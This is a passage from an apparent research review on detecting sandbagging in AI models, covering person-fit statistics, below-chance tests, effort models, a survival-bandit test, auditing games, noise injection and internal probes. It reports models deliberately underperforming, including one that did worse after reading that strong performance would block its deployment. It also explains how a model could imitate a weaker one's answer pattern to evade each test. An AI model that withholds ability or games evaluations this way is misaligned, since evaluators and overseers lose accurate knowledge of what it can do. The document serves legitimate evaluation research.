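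The battery gives researchers a common set of scales, but its paper doesn't estimate θ for any AI system. Its designers expect the quality of the rubrics to become clear as others test how well they predict behavior. They also leave open whether some distinctions taken from human psychology, such as the one between valuing achievement and needing it, apply to AI systems. The ultracrepidarianism scale is directly relevant to abstention, but none of the 28 scales covers refusing requests or deliberately underperforming.

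## Detecting withheld effort from patterns of right and wrong answers

If an AI model answers every question but hides its ability behind ordinary-looking wrong answers, the evaluator has no non-answers to count or ask about again, but can still examine which items the model got right and wrong. A test taker that solves hard items but fails easy ones looks suspicious, and its total score doesn't show this pattern. Psychometricians developed statistics to detect such patterns in human exams, where they can be signs of cheating or carelessness.

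### The person-fit statistic

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test taker's answers are, given its estimated trait level. Drasgow, Levine and Williams published a widely used version, l_z, in 1985:

l_z = (L − E) / √V

L = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

Here P is the chance of success on an item at the estimated trait level, and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. L is the log-probability of the observed row of answers. E and V are the mean and variance of L when the test taker answers as the IRT model predicts. A strongly negative l_z means the row is much less probable than usual under that model.

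Take three items on which an AI model's chances of success are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Then E is −1.34 and √V is 0.93.

| Answers, from easiest to hardest | Probability | L | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong | 0.405 | −0.90 | +0.5 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 0.405 | −0.90 | +0.5 |
| right, wrong, right | 0.045 | −3.10 | −1.9 |
| wrong, right, right | 0.005 | −5.30 | −4.2 |

Three of these patterns have two correct answers, but their l_z values range from +0.5 to −4.2. Getting the middle item right or wrong doesn't change l_z because both results are equally likely.

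An AI model can avoid detection by answering every item as a weaker model would. Suppose its true θ is 2.2 and it imitates a model with θ = 0 on items with difficulties of −2.2, 0 and 2.2.

| Item | Chance if it tries | Chance it displays | Right answers it must withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |

The researcher will estimate θ as about 0, and the answers will fit that estimate as well as an honest weak model's would, so no cutoff for l_z can separate the two models.

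Withholding the same share of answers at every difficulty is easier to detect because it causes extra failures on easy items. In the earlier example, the AI model that tried only 70% of all items would have an expected l_z of about −3.7 with ten items at each of the three difficulties. To avoid detection, it would have to know roughly how hard each item is for other models and fail more often on the harder ones.

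A low l_z indicates an odd pattern of answers but not its cause. An AI model that withholds its knowledge of chemistry will fail easy chemistry items and pass hard items elsewhere, but so will one whose training included little chemistry. Wrong answer keys and a tendency to answer "No" can also lower l_z. The statistic depends on all the assumptions of the IRT model, so any violation of local independence can look like withheld effort.

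### Cautious models on HarmBench

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which also reported the three safety factors, tested l_z on 196 HarmBench items. In each run, a system prompt told a language model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The prompt had plain, persona and incentive versions. The caution applied to every item (the uniform condition), only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered).

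The test flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower. This cutoff was the 10th percentile among 171 models run without the cautious prompts, which set the false-alarm rate at 10%. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the 10th percentile would be −1.28, so it was sensible to set the cutoff from real models. The table shows how many runs the test flagged.

| Scope of the caution | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
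|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |

The test detects selective caution well, and the results barely changed under the plain prompt when the researchers used only 100 items. For uniform caution, two of the three prompts gave detection rates of 18% and 20%, not much above the false-alarm rate. The samples are small, so even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 74% to 98% for selective caution and 19% to 55% for uniform caution.

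A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if sandbagging is rare. If five of 100 models are selectively cautious, the test would flag about five of those and nine or ten of the other 95. The researchers describe the rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine.

HarmBench rewards refusals, so the cautious prompts in these runs raised scores instead of lowering them, and the models were not hiding any ability. The paper calls this sandbagging in a wider sense that includes acting safer than usual. A flagged model typically refused requests that few models refuse while complying with some that most models refuse. The study therefore shows that l_z can detect a selective shift in refusals, but it does not show whether l_z can detect a model that gives wrong answers to chemistry questions it could answer correctly. The same formula applies in both cases,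 but refusing more requests may be easier for a model than producing believable errors on questions of the right difficulty. The researchers also note that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that scheme and vary their responses more adversarially.

### Comparison with an earlier record

The same researchers also tested for uniform caution by re-estimating θ from 40 items and comparing the result with the model's earlier estimate. They flagged a run if the two estimates differed by more than the smallest difference a 40-item test can detect at that level. Uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those l_z had missed under the plain and persona prompts.

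Targeted and triggered caution raised θ by only 0.24 to 0.35, too little for a 40-item test to detect reliably. The two tests complement each other, and together they flagged 94% to 97% of the runs in every scope. Using both cannot lower the false-alarm rate, so the combined rate is at least the l_z test's 10%.

The comparison shows that behavior changed, but not which record reflects the model's usual behavior. If a model refused 60% of harmful requests in March and 85% in September, it may have become strategically cautious in September, it may have been unusually compliant in March, or its developer may have retrained it in between. Such changes do happen without any strategy by the model. One service in the study disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 34% of TruthfulQA items, when ordinary variation between runs would have produced about 2%. The comparison would also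 show no change for a model that had been cautious in every evaluation, including the first.

Comparing a model's results at different times is more informative about ability than about refusal. If a model scores 80% on a set of hard open-ended questions and later 50%, the higher score is usually the better guide to what it could do at the time, because it's difficult to get such questions right without the ability. Leaked answers are the main exception. The drop could still come from retraining that damaged the skill. For refusals, neither the higher nor the lower rate is the better guide, because a model can easily produce either.

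### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

Experiments on multiple-choice questions come closer to detecting hidden ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing and guesses among ten options will be right about 10% of the time. A score significantly below that suggests the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

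A score below chance is strong evidence of withheld effort, but a model can withhold a lot without scoring that low. On a test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 46% on average. If it deliberately avoids the right answer on half of the items it knows, it still scores 26%. Its score falls below 10% only if it does this on more than 90% of the items it knows, and doing it on all of them lowers the score only to 6%.

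Cacioli gave three small language models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and told them to underperform. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. When the prompt instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%, so both were able to avoid right answers.

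The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but by favoring certain positions in the list of options. It chose E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored 33 percentage points higher when prompted to underperform than when answering normally. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) then moved the options to new positions, and the preference for E remained. When prompted to underperform, Llama was right on 72% of the questions whose correct answer was E and 4% of those whose correct answer was A, compared with 38% overall when it answered normally.

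A researcher can detect such a preference without knowing the right answers, by computing the entropy of the chosen positions:

entropy = −Σ q ln q / ln 10

where q is the share of answers at each of the ten positions. The entropy is 1 if all the positions are equally common and 0 if the model always chooses the same one. Llama's fell from 0.97 to 0.68. But Cacioli found this in only one of the three models, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. A model that chose wrong answers by their content would leave no such trace, so the method may work worst on the most capable models.

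For person-fit statistics, it matters whether deliberate errors fall on hard items. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) measures this as the correlation between an item's difficulty and success on it, for two 8-billion-parameter Llama models under several instructions. Each model answered each item once per instruction, so "difficult" here means only that the same model got the item wrong when answering normally.

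| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vague adversarial | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Deliberately underperform | −0.37 | −0.36 |
| Imitate a weaker model | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | +0.07 | −0.01 |

Under the vague instruction, accuracy dropped by about eight percentage points in both models, and each model's correct answers were still mostly on items it normally got right. Many of these rows would probably pass a person-fit test. The most explicit instruction had the opposite effect from the one intended. Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9% of the questions, and did the same when the prompt contained no question. If it had recognized and avoided right answers, it would have failed the easy items and guessed on the hard ones, producing a clearly positive correlation.

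### Effort and no-effort states

Person-fit statistics judge a whole row. Other psychometric models try to classify single answers, by assuming that a test taker is either making an effort on an item or not. The effort-moderated model, which Wise and DeMars proposed in 2006, is a simple version for multiple-choice tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models*, write it as

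P(correct) = F × [c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))] + (1 − F) × 1/h

where F is 1 for an answer given with effort and 0 for one given without, c is the guessing floor and h is the number of options. With effort, the chance of success follows an ordinary IRT curve. Without it, the test taker guesses at random.

Suppose a student takes 40 items with four options each, gets 24 of 30 right with effort, and guesses 3 of the other 10 correctly. The total score is 68%, but the success rate with effort is 80%. Since the chance of a lucky guess doesn't depend on ability (θ), the no-effort answers don't affect the estimate of θ. The model in effect treats them as missing at random.

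The formula is useful only if the researcher knows F. In computer-based tests for people, researchers can get it from response time, because nobody can read and solve a physics problem in two seconds. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a common cutoff of 10% of the average time on the item or 10 seconds, whichever is lower. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* analyzed a test in which thresholds based on the 10% rule ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds, with a median of 3. The method misses anyone who waits past the cutoff before guessing.

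Without response times, we again have the problem of separating w from p in the product w × p. Mixture models can still estimate the effortful and effortless states from the answers alone, by assuming how item difficulties differ between the two states. Liu and colleagues report the criticisms that this assumption may not hold and that sorting people into an effortful and an effortless class ignores that anyone may stop trying on some items.

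Liu and colleagues add a second latent trait for the tendency to try, much like the trait for readiness to answer in an IRT tree. In their simulations, this model gave the most accurate estimates of ability when effort and ability were strongly correlated. But they supplied the true effort status (F) of every answer, so the simulations don't test whether a researcher could identify the no-effort answers. Effort-moderated scores also become too imprecise to use when more than about 80% of the answers lack effort, which could easily happen with a model that sandbags throughout a test.

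### Reasoning length instead of response time

The obvious substitute for response time in language models is the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model generates before it answers. This number reflects how demanding a task is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, used more reasoning tokens on the items that took people longer, even after controlling for question length.

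Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, built reasoning length into an IRT model. One equation describes the chance of a right answer and the other describes the number of tokens T:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

ln T = ω − φτ + error

Here ω is an item's usual reasoning length on a logarithmic scale, τ is the language model's "speed", and φ is the item's sensitivity to speed. The researchers also estimated the correlation between θ and τ. They fitted the statistical model to four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 138 combinations of language model and prompt. The correlation was strongly negative on all four sets, so more able language models tended to reason for longer. Including reasoning lengths also reduced the average prediction error for unseen items from 0.269 to 0.183.

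The method is poorly suited to finding withheld effort, though, because it treats short reasoning as a sign of low ability. With the correlation of −0.8 that the researchers used in their simulations, a language model that raises its speed by one standard deviation lowers its expected θ by 0.8 before its answers are counted. If a model cut its reasoning short in order to fail, both the wrong answers and the brevity would lower its ability estimate. An effort model would instead give those answers less weight. Xu and colleagues leave mixture models to future work, and they suggest them mainly for language models that reason at length and still get the answer wrong.

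A token threshold would make sense on tasks that a model can't solve without writing out steps. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested DeepSeek models on logical functions of increasing complexity. When the V3 model had to answer directly, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or lower as complexity increased, whereas the R1 model, which reasons at length, stayed almost perfect. On the complex functions, an immediate answer from a model that normally reasons is comparable to a student's two-second answer. But the threshold can't apply to every task, because language models often recall facts without visible reasoning. Llama-3-8B scored 38% on MMLU-Pro, nearly four times the chance rate, while answering with only a letter.

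A short chain of reasoning may reflect withheld effort, but it may also reflect an efficient method or a limit on output. A long chain is even weaker evidence of full effort, since a model can work through a problem properly and then choose a wrong answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that models could underperform by imitating harmless behavior, leaving no signs in their reasoning or outputs. Response time helps detect low effort in people because there is a physical limit on how fast they read and think. For most questions, nobody has found a comparable minimum number of tokens that a language model needs.

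### A test based on the agent's motives

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) instead works out how a rational sandbagging agent would behave and looks for that pattern. The agent faces 50 evaluation tasks and chooses one of five actions on each. Each action leads at random to one of six outcomes, scored from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The most dangerous action averages 78.4 points and the safest 2.4.

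The agent wants a high danger score, but the evaluators shut it down if its running total reaches a threshold, and it then loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for T′ more steps. Its expected total reward is therefore

reward during the evaluation + P(passing) × T′ × 78.4

With T′ = 100, passing is worth 7,840 points, far more than the agent could collect during the evaluation. Dyer and colleagues compute the best strategy exactly, and it is often to take safer actions than the agent would otherwise choose. With a threshold of 1,000 points, the agent takes the most dangerous action for about five to ten steps and then switches to a mixture of safer ones.

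The statistical test compares how probable the sequence of scores is under this strategy and under incompetence. Dyer and colleagues define an incompetent agent as one that always takes the safest action. The test calculates

probability of the scores if incompetent / probability of the scores if sandbagging

and concludes that the agent is incompetent if the ratio exceeds a cutoff. Sandbagging is the null hypothesis, so the significance level is the risk of clearing an agent that is in fact sandbagging.

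Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind for every setting. With a threshold of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds almost perfectly, even when T′ was 10²⁰⁰. With a threshold of 200, it worked reasonably well for T′ = 10 and T′ = 100. With a threshold of 100, it worked reasonably well for T′ = 10 but was almost useless for T′ = 100. A strict threshold forces the sandbagging agent to choose the safest action nearly all the time, as the incompetent agent does.

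The researchers conclude that evaluators should keep an agent from learning how strict the test is or how much freedom it will have afterwards. Making the real threshold more lenient would also help the test, but it would allow more dangerous behavior. The strictest threshold isn't practical even for honest agents, because with the paper's outcome probabilities, an agent that always takes the safest action would still reach 100 points in about 55% of evaluations.

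The high accuracy depends on the evaluator knowing the agent's goals, the threshold and the future freedom it expects, and the probabilities of all the outcomes. The evaluator must also define incompetence, and an honest agent of middling ability would match neither hypothesis. All the results come from simulations in which these assumptions hold exactly, and Cacioli described the test in April 2026 as still untried on real systems. Dyer and colleagues add that an advanced agent could foresee the test and sandbag in a way that avoids it. It could give up the early dangerous actions and behave like the incompetent agent from the start. The two probabilities would then describe the wrong strategy, and the test would probably clear the agent.

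## Whether behaviour alone can ever separate the two

An AI model that acts like an incompetent one on every task gives an evaluator the same data as a model that really is incompetent. The tests so far use limited records, but even a complete record would not separate these two cases.

A behavioral dataset records a model's outputs on any set of prompts. A score matrix is a passive record, because the researcher takes whatever prompts the benchmark contains. Researchers can also choose prompts to see how the outputs change, for example by varying instructions or penalties. With access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they can also change the model itself and record its outputs afterward. Those records are still behavioral, but they come from a different system, so using them as evidence about the original model requires an assumption about what the change did.

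By choosing prompts, a researcher can learn at most the model's whole policy, which is its output for every possible prompt. Suppose the researcher knows all of it.

### Many goals fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this situation for a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy knows only that p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy, because one can always define a planner that produces π from every reward function.

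In these terms, a language model is unwilling if its reward function doesn't favor right answers. Its ability is the share of right answers its planner would produce if the reward function gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The record only shows what the planner does with the model's actual reward function, which may be different from that one.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The table applies them to a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right. The last column follows from their definitions but isn't in their paper.

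| Pair | Value of each output | What the planner does | Right answers if being right were the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every output | Produces the observed outputs whatever the goal | 60 |
| Greedy | 1 for the observed output, 0 for others | Picks the output with the highest value | 100 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the observed output, 0 for others | Picks the output with the lowest value | 0 |

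If the model answers C to a question, for example, both pairs pick C, but the greedy pair gives it the highest value and the anti-greedy pair gives it the lowest. The same record is therefore consistent with an ability of 60%, 100% or 0%. This is more ambiguous than w × p, where ability can't be lower than the score. That limit assumes that a model never succeeds without trying to, but the anti-greedy model gets its 60 right answers by trying to avoid them and failing.

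Adding prompts doesn't help separate willingness from ability, because the policy already includes the reply to every prompt. If the model does better when told to try hard, the greedy pair assigns a value of 1 to the better answers whenever the prompt contains that instruction.

Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones like these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a pair. Suppose the simplest pair that fits π takes 10,000 bits. A program can compute π from that pair and then build any of the degenerate pairs from π with a few more instructions. If those instructions take 50 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,050 bits, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits π.

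Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For every pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, because −p does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well can also be described as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.

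These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, arguing that the true pair has to specify every human bias in detail. But the true pair could be the simplest if the shortest way to predict someone's actions is to simulate their goals and planning. Even a small advantage would then matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the relative weight by a factor of about 1,000. However, using a different programming language can create or reverse a difference of that size, so the advantage would be hard to rely on.

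### Exact imitation of a weaker model

The degenerate pairs involve strange goals, but an ordinary sandbagging model raises a similar problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from which inputs an agent can tell apart. Suppose a weak model can't tell hydrochloric acid from acetic acid and gives the pH of a 0.1 molar solution as 1 for both. A stronger model can tell them apart and knows the pH values are 1 and about 2.9. The stronger model can still answer 1 for both by treating the acids as the same, but the weak model can't give different answers to inputs it doesn't distinguish.

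Mahran proves that if a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, some rule for choosing its outputs would reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly. Even with harder questions or a more perceptive grader, an evaluator who sees only behaviour could not distinguish a model following that rule from the weaker one, because their records would be identical.

The theorem assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which excludes models that carry memories from one test to the next. It allows random sampling because the theory counts the random seed as part of the input. To use the imitating rule, the stronger model must know how the weaker one behaves and be able to compute the rule. The theory doesn't establish whether it can do this computation.

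If a model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, its answers can show that it is not that weaker model, but they don't prove that it is concealing anything. An honest model with unusual gaps in its knowledge could have given the same answers. Mahran concludes that behaviour can reveal concealment only under an assumption about how honest models behave. In a person-fit test, that assumption comes from the fitted IRT model.

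### What success and failure can show

Behavioral evidence is still useful despite both arguments. If a model correctly multiplies two five-digit numbers, then does so again with other numbers, it can multiply. Even this conclusion assumes that the right answers aren't failed attempts to be wrong, as they are under the anti-greedy pair, but hardly anyone would dispute that assumption.

Failure is weaker evidence about ability than success is. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task. Suppose also that an able model succeeds whenever it tries, and an unable one never succeeds. The table shows what the evaluator should conclude from a failure.

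| Chance that an able model withholds | Chance that the model is able, after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

A failure lowers the estimate unless able models always withhold. But the evaluator needs a source other than the failure itself for the figure in the first column. More failures add little if the model withholds consistently, because a thousand withheld answers look the same as a thousand honest mistakes. Successes can therefore establish a lower bound on ability, but an upper bound requires more evidence than failures alone.

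Consistently withholding correct answers may be difficult, however. If a model has an independent 1% chance of slipping and answering correctly on each question, it has a 99% chance of slipping at least once in 500 questions. A single correct answer is evidence of ability only on questions where a lucky guess is unlikely.

Current models often conceal their ability imperfectly when they have to work out how. The small models that Cacioli told to underperform either mostly ignored the instruction or favored certain answer positions. Mahran discusses a 2025 experiment by Li and co-workers in which models sandbagged while a monitor read their written reasoning. The monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. Most models also became worse at sandbagging when they tried to hide it. These results are encouraging for evaluators, but they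 provide little evidence about models trained to underperform.

### Assumptions about a model's aims

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that they often agree. Since observation alone can't support these judgments, people must share further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Despite their result, they hope that a minimal set of such assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

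A researcher might assume that a language model has no reason to withhold answers to harmless arithmetic, or that a harmless chemistry question takes the same skill as a dangerous one with the same structure. Either assumption could serve as an exclusion restriction, and both are much weaker than assuming that the model always tries.

Other sciences also rely on assumptions they can't check directly. Geologists who date a rock from its radioactive elements assume that decay rates haven't changed, although nobody could measure them a billion years ago. They trust the assumption partly because dating methods based on different elements agree. Similarly, if harmless equivalents, changed penalties and repeated samples all gave the same estimate of ability, researchers could trust it more.

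But unlike a rock, a strategic model can respond to the test. If it recognized that researchers were using harmless chemistry for comparison, it could underperform there too, and several methods would then agree on an estimate of its ability that was too low. Agreement between methods is most convincing when the model couldn't easily have anticipated all of them.

### Whether "if it tried" has a single answer

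So far, we have assumed that whether a model would succeed if it tried has a definite answer, even if the researcher may not be able to find it. For a language model, the answer can depend on what counts as trying. A model might fail to multiply two large numbers when it has to answer immediately, but succeed when it can write out the steps. Suppose another model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem in each attempt. With 100 independent attempts and a reliable proof checker, it has an 87% chance of finding a proof. Either percentage could reasonably describe its ability.

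Harding and Sharadin's definition deals with this by counting a model as able if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions. That suits the question of what a skilled user could get a model to do. But it makes ability depend on conditions that perhaps nobody has tried, so a model that is not sandbagging can appear to be withholding ability when the evaluator has chosen a poor prompt. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, even adding unrelated text to the prompt sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Different models responded to different prompts, and the auditors found no principled way to distinguish these gains from recovered ability.

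The answer also depends on what counts as the model. If the model is the whole deployed system, then, as Mahran points out, adding a tool makes a different system. A gain from adding a calculator shows what the new system can do, but it doesn't show that the old one was holding back.

Researchers can define ability more precisely by stating the prompt, tools, reasoning length and number of attempts. "Ability with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and no tools" is narrower than ability in general, but it ensures that researchers who disagree are discussing the same quantity. It may still be unclear whether the model was trying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cautions that its underperforming models may have had no conception of themselves as underperforming. They may have been somewhere between a model that needed a better prompt and one that deliberately concealed its ability.

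### Training on one demonstration

A researcher who retrains a model is no longer testing the same agent, so Mahran's theorem doesn't apply to the result. An auditing game tested how much retraining helps to detect sandbagging. A red team of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagging model performed better when its prompt contained a particular password, so the red team could confirm that it had hidden ability. A blue team of auditors didn't know the passwords or which models were sandbagging.

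In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. They were confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was sandbagging on a wide range of tasks. They also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. One of these was an ordinary small model to which the red team had added layers that did nothing, to make it look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of that size, so they found its honest mistakes suspicious. Their wrong idea of what an honest model would look like led to the kind of error Mahran describes.

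In the second phase, the auditors could train each model on demonstrations by a stronger model, and they mostly used a single correct demonstration of the task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. They also became less suspicious of one benign model. But they cleared Oak, which they had rightly suspected. Oak withheld its ability only on computer-security challenges. The auditors hadn't had time to train it on that task, and training on other tasks made no difference there. In total, they classified two of the five models correctly.

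After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of the security task would have raised Oak's score too. Training on the tested task therefore removed the underperformance from both models, but the other kinds of training were much less reliable. Teaching the models not to refuse harmful requests produced no gains. These findings come from two sandbagging models built on the same base model. The researchers also warn that underperformance triggered by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

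### Whether training reveals an ability or creates one

Every model acquires its skills through training, so training can create abilities. A single demonstration, however, arguably reveals an existing ability, because it contains too little information to teach a new one. A worked answer to one graduate-level physics question can't teach the physics needed for hundreds of others, and may only teach the model to answer properly. Cedar's results support this interpretation because its gains were largest on the tasks where it had been withholding the most, and training it on one task usually improved others.

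Some of the gains had a different source. Training always raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password. Training raised Oak's score on the security task by about 36 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 23 points might come from better use of the tools, a more suitable answer format or something the demonstration taught. A benign model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so a gain of that size doesn't show that a model was sandbagging.

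Training taught some models to win at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always answered the same moves the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration. Researchers could check for this by changing the opponent. If the model then loses, it has only learned a sequence of moves, because a model that had been hiding its skill should still play well.

The auditors' method also overstates gains, because they trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the highest score, which is partly due to chance. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and training has no effect on it. If the auditors test it on 100 questions after each of ten rounds, and the results vary independently, the best of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average. Choosing the round on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove this bias.

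Comparing the model's gain with an honest model's gain also helps if the two models are similar enough. But the comparison can't fully separate recovered ability from new ability, because an honest model that was closer to mastering the task would also gain more. The inference still depends on an assumption about how much a model can learn from a given amount of training. Researchers can test that assumption on models whose history they know, which is easier than testing assumptions about an unfamiliar model's motives.

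The distinction matters less for some safety decisions. If one demonstration is enough to make a model good at a dangerous task, anyone with access to its weights and a suitable demonstration could do this, whether the model already had the ability but didn't show it or had almost learned it.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise may disrupt sandbagging without teaching the model anything. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, argued that random changes to the weights should hardly ever make an honest model much better. In a sandbagging model, they might disrupt the underperformance before they damage the skill. To test this, the researchers tried about 100 levels of noise and calculated

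improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

They ran five trials of this, each with different random noise, and used the largest ratio. The table compares several models when they were underperforming and when they were not.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when not underperforming | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
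| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Training | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A large ratio can occur even when the model recovered little ability. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means its accuracy without noise was below 10%. On a test with four options per question, noise that made the model guess at random would raise its accuracy to about 25%. The improvement is more informative on open-ended mathematics, where guessing rarely works.

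Mistral Large is the most interesting case because the prompt told it to do its best. During the task, it came across a note saying that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well, and it then did worse. Adding noise restored its performance. But this is one model on a small set of problems, and, as Mahran observes, the experiment doesn't establish what motivated the model.

Tice and colleagues described the noise response as a reliable signal of sandbagging, but later tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* were less favorable. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent across tasks, and noise often improved the models even after the password had unlocked their ability. An auditor who saw a ratio of 1.06 couldn't tell whether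 the model was sandbagging.

Mahran suggests that noise raises the score only if the mechanism that causes underperformance breaks before the skill does. He predicts smaller improvements on tasks that need many steps of processing, because noise destroys the skill sooner. If he is right, the test will work worst on difficult tasks, which often matter most for safety. Existing experiments don't test his prediction directly.

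### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine how a model produces an answer without changing the model. If a model works out that 23 + 34 is 57 and then reports 58, its internal activity may contain some trace of 57. Researchers can look for such traces with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true.

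The auditors in the game used deception probes, which gave Cedar high scores on many tasks and lower scores when the password unlocked its ability. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. They had some reason for caution, because the probes also responded to harmless habits such as using double negatives, and didn't work on Oak.

A probe also has to outperform classifiers that use only features of the question, because these can often predict that a model will fail on an obscure topic. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made this comparison in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, probing each model's activations just before it began its answer.

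One set of probes predicted whether a model would give a wrong answer or say that it didn't know. (Kazei calls saying so refusal, but here it is called abstention.) The probes beat the best question-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 2.2 points, which could have been random variation.

Other probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and Llama had the clearest signal. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its probe beat the question-based classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. Llama's probe kept most of its advantage when Kazei applied it to other datasets without retraining, but the other two models' probes transferred poorly. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal for abstention without a comparably clear one for correctness.

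Kazei suggests that this difference arises because the model itself decides whether to abstain, while correctness also depends on the world. The model's final internal state before it starts answering must contain the decision to abstain or answer in some form, but a model that confidently believes a falsehood may have no internal sign of the error. Internal evidence may therefore be better for detecting a decision to withhold than for measuring how much the model knows.

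Kazei also altered Qwen's activations to suppress abstention. Of 30 questions on which it had abstained, Qwen then answered 23 wrongly and still gave non-answers to five, so at most two were right. Most of its originally correct answers stayed correct under the same change. Qwen therefore seems to have had little hidden knowledge about these questions. But all of its abstentions concerned events after its training data ended, which it had little chance of knowing. Questions that a model declines because they are dangerous could give a very different result.

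Internal evidence is also one-sided. As Mahran proves, a probe that separates two inputs shows that the model's activations differ between them, but a probe that doesn't separate them may have missed a difference. Finding 57 in the model's activations would be good evidence that it had worked out the sum, if the probe wasn't doing the addition itself, but not finding it would prove little. A model trained to imitate a weaker one might also produce the weaker model's answer directly, without working out the right one, so there would be no hidden answer to find even if the model could do the sum.

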